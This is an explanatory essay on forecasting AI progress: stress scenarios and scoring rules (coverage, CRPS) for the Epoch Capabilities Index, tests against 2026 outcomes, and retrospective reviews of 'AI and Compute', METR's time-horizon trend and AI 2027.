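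A clear advantage of a mixture over thicker tails is that its extreme paths have causes, so they can include long stops and can affect compute and capability together. But its tail percentiles mostly reflect the experts' probability judgements and the forecaster's choice of event size. Running thousands of simulations makes these percentiles look more precise without adding evidence.

Stress scenarios avoid the question of probability. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of advanced AI with military planning, in which planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. For the ECI in the year from July 2026, starting at 162.5, a small set could look like this:

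| Stress scenario | Gains in the four quarters | ECI after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long stop | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 162.5 |
| Pause, then catching up | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 178.5 |
| Single jump, twice the record | 13.2, 4, 4, 4 | 187.7 |
| Jump, then a doubled pace | 13.2, 8, 8, 8 | 199.7 |

The scenario in which progress pauses and then catches up ends almost exactly where an ordinary year does, so it would not show up as extreme in percentiles of the final value. But a safety team that relaxed during the pause would then face 16 points of progress in six months. The single jump tests whether an organisation can respond within one quarter, and the long stop tests whether it can keep paying for its data centres.

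This approach depends on someone thinking of the right scenarios and keeping their number reasonable. Without probabilities, planners also can't determine how much to spend on preparing for each one. A cheap precaution that helps in several scenarios is easy to justify, but whether to pay for an expensive one that helps only after a 13-point jump depends on how likely the jump is.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tying such plans to observable triggers. Their examples include an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if progress is rapid, and that monitoring should look for sudden departures from trends as well as extend them. For the ECI, a quarterly gain above 7.2 points would be a reasonable trigger, because the pace since April 2024 should produce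 one only about once in 20 quarters. Two quarters in a row without a new leader could be the trigger for a stop.

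## Testing scenario sets against what happened

The 90% ranges of a good scenario set should contain the outcome nine times in ten (calibration) and be as narrow as possible while doing so (sharpness). Calibration alone is possible without knowing anything about AI. Someone who forecasts a quarterly ECI gain between −1,000 and 1,000 points nine times, and a gain of exactly 500 the tenth time, will be right nine times in ten.

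### Counting hits

A coverage check counts how often outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges. The next table shows this check for the last six quarters of the ECI data. Each forecast uses only the gains from April 2024 up to the quarter before the one being forecast. With so few gains, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a resampled set are the smallest and largest past gains. The random walk is the version with a Student-t distribution, cut off at zero.

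| Quarter | Gain | 90% range from resampling | 90% range from the random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 2.2 | 3.1–6.6 | 0–11.6 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.1 | 2.2–6.6 | 0–10.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.0 | 2.2–6.6 | 0–8.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 4.7 | 2.0–6.6 | 0–8.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 | 2.0–6.6 | 0.1–7.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.6 | 2.0–6.6 | 0.4–7.4 |

The resampled ranges contain four of the six gains. The random walk's ranges contain all six, but they are about twice as wide on average.

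Four hits is about what resampling should achieve, even if the gains are perfectly interchangeable. With n past gains, the next one falls between the smallest and the largest with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

That probability is 50% with three past gains and 78% with eight, and the six probabilities add up to 4.0 expected hits. The method did as well as it could, but "90%" is the wrong label for its ranges. The hit count alone wouldn't have shown this, because six ranges with true 90% coverage would still produce four or fewer hits about 11% of the time.

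Recording where each outcome lands in the scenario set is also useful. Over many forecasts, a tenth of the outcomes should land in each tenth of the set. If most land near the middle, the set is too wide, and if they pile up at both ends, it is too narrow. Both outcomes that resampling missed fell below its range, because the early pools consisted mostly of the fast quarters of late 2024.

These hindcasts are an easier test of both methods than real forecasts would have been. The forecaster starts the pool in April 2024 because of a break that was hard to recognise at the time, and uses scores that Epoch AI revised after the forecast dates. A stricter test would use only the edition of the index that existed on each forecast date.

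### Scoring the whole distribution

A forecaster can measure calibration and sharpness together with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a scenario set it is

CRPS = average distance from the scenarios to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two scenarios

The average distance between scenarios includes each scenario paired with itself. If every scenario has the same value, this distance is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute forecast error. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the series, so an ECI forecast is scored in ECI points. The CRPS is twice the quantile score averaged over all percentiles.

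Suppose a set has three equally likely gains of 2, 4 and 6 points, and the outcome is 4. The average distance to the outcome is 1.33 and half the average distance between scenarios is 0.89, so the score is 0.44. Here is the same set beside a narrower and a wider one:

| Scenarios | Score if the gain is 4 | Score if the gain is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 0.44 | 3.11 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 0.89 | 2.22 |

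The CRPS scores one date at a time, so it misses errors in the path. Suppose the frontier gains 4 points in each of two quarters. One set has two scenarios, the first gaining 2 points then 6, and the second gaining 6 then 2. Another set has gains of 4 then 4 in every scenario. Both sets get a perfect score for the two-quarter total, although only the second set has the right path. The energy score fixes this by treating each path as a point and using straight-line distances between points in the same formula. It gives 1.41 to the uneven set and 0 to the even one.

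For extremes, forecasters can give more weight to part of the scale. The CRPS is also the area under a squared difference:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1[x ≥ y] )² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value up to x, y is the outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Integrating only over values above 6.6 points, the largest recorded ECI gain, gives a score for the upper tail. After a gain of 4.5 points, sets resampled from past gains score 0 and the random walk about 0.004. After a gain of 10, the resampled sets would score 3.4 and the random walk 3.2. A tail score therefore provides almost no information until an extreme gain occurs. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, is much harsher, with an infinite penalty for any distribution that has zero density there.

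Judging forecasters only on the extreme quarters rewards people who always predict an extreme, a problem Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who had forecast a gain of 7 points every quarter since April 2024 would have missed the two fastest quarters by an average of 0.65 points, compared with 2.35 for someone who always forecast 4. Over all nine quarters, however, the forecast of 7 would have missed by an average of 3.0 points, and the forecast of 4 by 1.4.

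### How little three years can settle

Xie could average the scores of load forecasts over years of hourly demand. The ECI record contains three separate years, and the first cannot be forecast because no earlier data exist, so a one-year forecast can be tested only twice.

Of the two tests starting in April, the first missed and the second hit. The first forecast was made in March 2024, just before the pace rose. The second, made a year later by resampling the four quarters since the break, gave a 90% range of 11.5 to 24.9, and the frontier gained 13.0. One hit in two tests is compatible with any true coverage from about 1% to 99%.

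Even a third test would change little. Suppose someone thinks a method's 90% ranges are equally likely to contain the outcome 90% of the time or only 70% of the time. The chance that all three outcomes fall inside the ranges is 73% in the first case and 34% in the second, so a perfect record raises the probability that the ranges are sound only from 50% to 68%. Checking the probability given to a rare jump is harder still. If a jump has a one-in-20 chance each year, there is an 86% chance that three years will pass without one. After three such years, a forecaster who said that jumps were impossible would look slightly better than one who gave the correct probability.

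The next table shows how many independent tests are needed to catch a faulty range 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of rejecting a sound one.

| Claimed | True | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range contains the outcome 90% of the time | 80% | about 70 |
| 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile | 10% | about 150 |

For quarterly forecasts, that means 17 and 37 years. Overlapping forecasts, like those in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, don't shorten the wait much. Adding other capability series helps less than it seems to, because one advance, such as reasoning models, can move all of them in the same quarter.

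### The third quarter of 2026

The gains after June 2026 are a fairer test of the methods because the data set ends there. In the table that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September, Claude Fable 5 leads at the end of June with 162.48. No model from July or August passed it. The closest were Claude Opus 5 at 161.59 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI's page on that model lists its score as 167.

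The gain for the quarter is therefore about 4.5 points, or between 4.0 and 5.0 allowing for rounding. This figure is provisional because Epoch AI may score other September models later, and because the two scores come from slightly different dates, as the 1 September table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. Both scores, however, predate a change in Epoch AI's method.

Taking the starting score from an older edition would have distorted the result. In June, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Fable 5. Subtracting that from 167 would have given a gain of 6 points, a third more than the gain from the September score.

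The next table compares the provisional gain with the forecasts. The shifted-history set contains the first quarter of each of the ten past years. The last column shows what the scores would have been if the gain had been 2.1 points, about as slow as in the first and third quarters of 2025.

| Method, using data to June 2026 | 90% range for the gain | CRPS for 4.5 points | CRPS if the gain had been 2.1 |
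|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk since the break | 0.7–7.2 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Resampling, last 9 quarters | 2.0–6.6 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Resampling, all 13 quarters | 0–6.6 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Shifted history, ten past years | 0–6.6 | 1.58 | 0.56 |

All four ranges contain the outcome, so the methods differ in CRPS but not in coverage. Their CRPS ranking is the same for any gain between 4.0 and 5.0. The two methods that use only the faster period did best because the quarter's gain was typical of that period. A slow quarter would have reversed the ranking almost completely. The result is therefore mild evidence that the faster pace has continued, but hardly any evidence about which method is better.

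Shifted history did worst partly because of an arbitrary limit on where its scenarios can start. A full year has to follow each starting date, so no scenario can begin with any of the three most recent quarters, two of which had gains close to 4.5 points.

Epoch's own trend line also passes. For a record-setting model on 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 points above the line, and Epoch had frozen the data two days before the release. However, the part of the interval from 162.0 to 162.48 was impossible, because a new record had to be above 162.48.

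The result of a test also depends on its date. At the end of August, the frontier hadn't moved for nearly twelve weeks and was more than 2.5 points below the trend line, which looked like a slowdown. Three days later it was above the line. Epoch's interval applies to the next record-setting model but gives no probabilities for when that model will arrive, so a long pause can't contradict it. Scenarios for the level of the frontier also have to predict the timing correctly.

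### The fourth quarter and the new scale

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index by 17 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra that day, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But nobody can yet compare the two models' scores directly with the June level, because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November.

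The new version uses a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises a concern about how perfect benchmark scores are treated. On an S-shaped curve that only approaches 100%, a perfect score implies unlimited ability, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. The log-odds are 4.6 at a score of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the choice of replacement can matter a lot, especially for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

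A fair test of the fourth quarter needs Fable 5's score and the year-end leader's score from the same new edition. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now 20 points apart. If it does, a forecaster can convert the gain back to the old units:

old gain = 20 × (new end − new start) / (new GPT-5 score − new Claude 3.5 Sonnet score)

This works if the new method only shifts the scale or stretches it evenly. If it stretches some parts of the scale more than others, no single conversion factor is right for all models.

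In the old units, the forecasts for the end of 2026 are:

| Method | 90% range for the ECI frontier |
|---|---|
| Resampling, last 9 quarters | 167.6–173.8 |
| Resampling, all 13 quarters | 162.5–173.3 |
| Shifted history, ten past years | 162.5–175.2 |
| Random walk since the break | 165.6–175.2 |
| Epoch AI's trend line | 166.2–176.3 |

A level of 170 would fall inside all five ranges. A level of 174 would fall outside both resampled ranges but inside the other three. Reaching 174 would take a gain of only 7 points after September, barely above the record. The resampled ranges could therefore fail without any dramatic event, because they draw on a limited pool of past gains.

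Launch benchmarks suggest that progress continued in the fourth quarter, but they don't measure the gain in ECI points. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 percentage points on a coding benchmark and by 10 on a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than both on the workflow test.

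A prediction market offers another forecast for the same date. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave these probabilities:

| Highest score of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 6% |
| 160–165 | 11% |
| 165–170 | 21% |
| 170–175 | 29% |
| 175–180 | 19% |
| 180 or more | 14% |

For ranges like these, forecasters use a simpler version of the CRPS. At each boundary, they take the forecast probability of a score below it, subtract 1 if the outcome was below it, and square the result. Adding up the squares over the market's seven original boundaries gives 0.31 if the year ends between 170 and 175, and 0.55 if it ends between 165 and 170. Equal probabilities for all eight original ranges would score 0.69 in both cases, which is worse than the traders' forecast.

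The market's rules require the resolver to use Epoch AI's latest official scores, even if Epoch AI has changed its method. If what the scores mean has changed, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Traders were therefore betting partly on Epoch AI's statistical choices, which no model of AI progress would predict.

### "AI and Compute"

Older extrapolations can be tested against more years of data. In May 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would stop soon, but didn't promise that it would continue.

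The largest run in its data was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. Extending the trend from there gives:

| Date | Extrapolated compute | Model with known or estimated compute | Extrapolation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 300 times |
| March 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 times |
| July 2025 | 3 × 10³¹ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 55,000 times |

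The July 2025 value would have required about 8 billion H100 chips running for 100 days. A check against plausible budgets and chip supply would have ruled it out years earlier.

Much of the early error comes from starting at one of the two Go systems, which were far above the trend for other models. GPT-3 came two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero but used only about twice as much compute. A projection that starts from GPT-3 and uses the 3.4-month doubling time still overshoots Grok 4 by a factor of about 185. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, which is a doubling time of 5.8 months.

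Epoch AI later dated the slowdown in compute growth to around 2018, the year the article appeared. The article's growth rate described the previous six years reasonably well but predicted the next two very poorly. Its readers would have needed scenarios with a break in the trend, but the record at the time contained no similar slowdown they could use to estimate one.

### METR's seven-month doubling

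METR's forecast erred in the opposite direction. Its March 2025 paper on time horizons gave a long-run doubling time of 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 346 days later, the trend implied

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast. The error was almost two doublings, or more than a year of progress at the forecast rate.

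Changes in measurement explain part of the gap. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of about 170 tasks with one of 228. If the new suite lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the old-suite equivalent is 7.7 hours. METR's alternative calculations gave between 7.6 and 9 hours. All of these estimates are still well over twice the forecast, a bigger gap than METR's usual error bars.

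The same paper reported a faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of about four months. From the same starting point, that trend gives roughly 7 hours in February 2026, which is close to the adjusted measurements but below the published 12 hours. A scenario set that gave the two trends equal weight would have included a value near the outcome, but most people quoted only the seven-month doubling time.

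In a note nine months after the paper, one of METR's researchers acknowledged that horizons had already grown about sixfold, whereas doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth. The researcher still maintained that the paper had done well on its most important numbers, the long-run slope and the forecast of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030.

The slope has held up. A line fitted from 2019 to Opus 4.5 on the new suite still gives a doubling time of 196.5 days. But an estimate that spans 13 doublings hardly moves when the latest value is one or two doublings too high, so the slope can stay stable even when a one-year forecast is bad. The 2030 date remains untested and now looks late. Growth from 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 167 hours in April 2028 with a 207-day doubling time, or in May 2027 with a four-month doubling time.

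Both the forecast and the outcome mostly concern software and research tasks. The same note reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower than for software. A correct forecast of METR's measure could therefore still be far off for office work that consists mainly of clicking through forms.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. It estimated that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that August.

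In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. This assumes that every part of the story is late by the same proportion, which is unlikely in a story about accelerating feedback.

A later estimate is closer to the original schedule. In the story, AI systems had doubled the leading company's pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those models, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI research and development inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

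The match may be partly luck, because the story's figure covers algorithmic progress due to AI assistance, while a company's overall progress can also speed up with more compute or staff. People also disagree about the outcome. Thezvi argues that the estimate contradicts Anthropic's decision not to treat the model as having crossed its threshold for automated research.

*AI 2027* is also a single path, so it has no coverage to check. It can be months early and still have been a sensible scenario to include in a set. The simulations behind it give median dates from late 2027 to early 2032, all of which are still in the future.

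### Which forecasts people remember

"AI and Compute", METR's trend and *AI 2027* are not a random sample of forecasts, because they are famous. People share a forecast because its claim is surprising or its chart is simple, and they return to it when it proves strikingly right or wrong. Few people would repeat a dull forecast that the ECI will rise by 3 to 5 points next quarter, although that forecast has usually been correct since 2024.

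Selection can make luck look like skill. Suppose 20 forecasters each have an independent 10% chance of coming close to the outcome by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 88%. If people remember only the successful one, they learn almost nothing about how accurate that person's next forecast will be. Critics can select in the other direction by quoting only the worst of the 20 forecasts.

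Once results are in, forecasters can also choose which outcome to judge a forecast by, so a forecast has to name its measure in advance. Someone who expected rapid progress could cite the ECI record set in September, while a sceptic could cite *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). That paper tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

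METR's long-run trend was too slow during the same period of fast progress in which *AI 2027* moved closer to its schedule, so the two cases are not independent evidence about whether forecasters tend to be too cautious. "AI and Compute" covers a different period and a different series, and it suggests the opposite tendency.

A fair record would include every forecast from a fixed source, whether or not anyone remembers it. Epoch AI's table comes close for one method, because it lists a central value and a 90% prediction interval for every week up to 1 January 2027. Publishers of scenario sets can do the same by archiving every path with the data edition, the measure and the rule for handling revisions.
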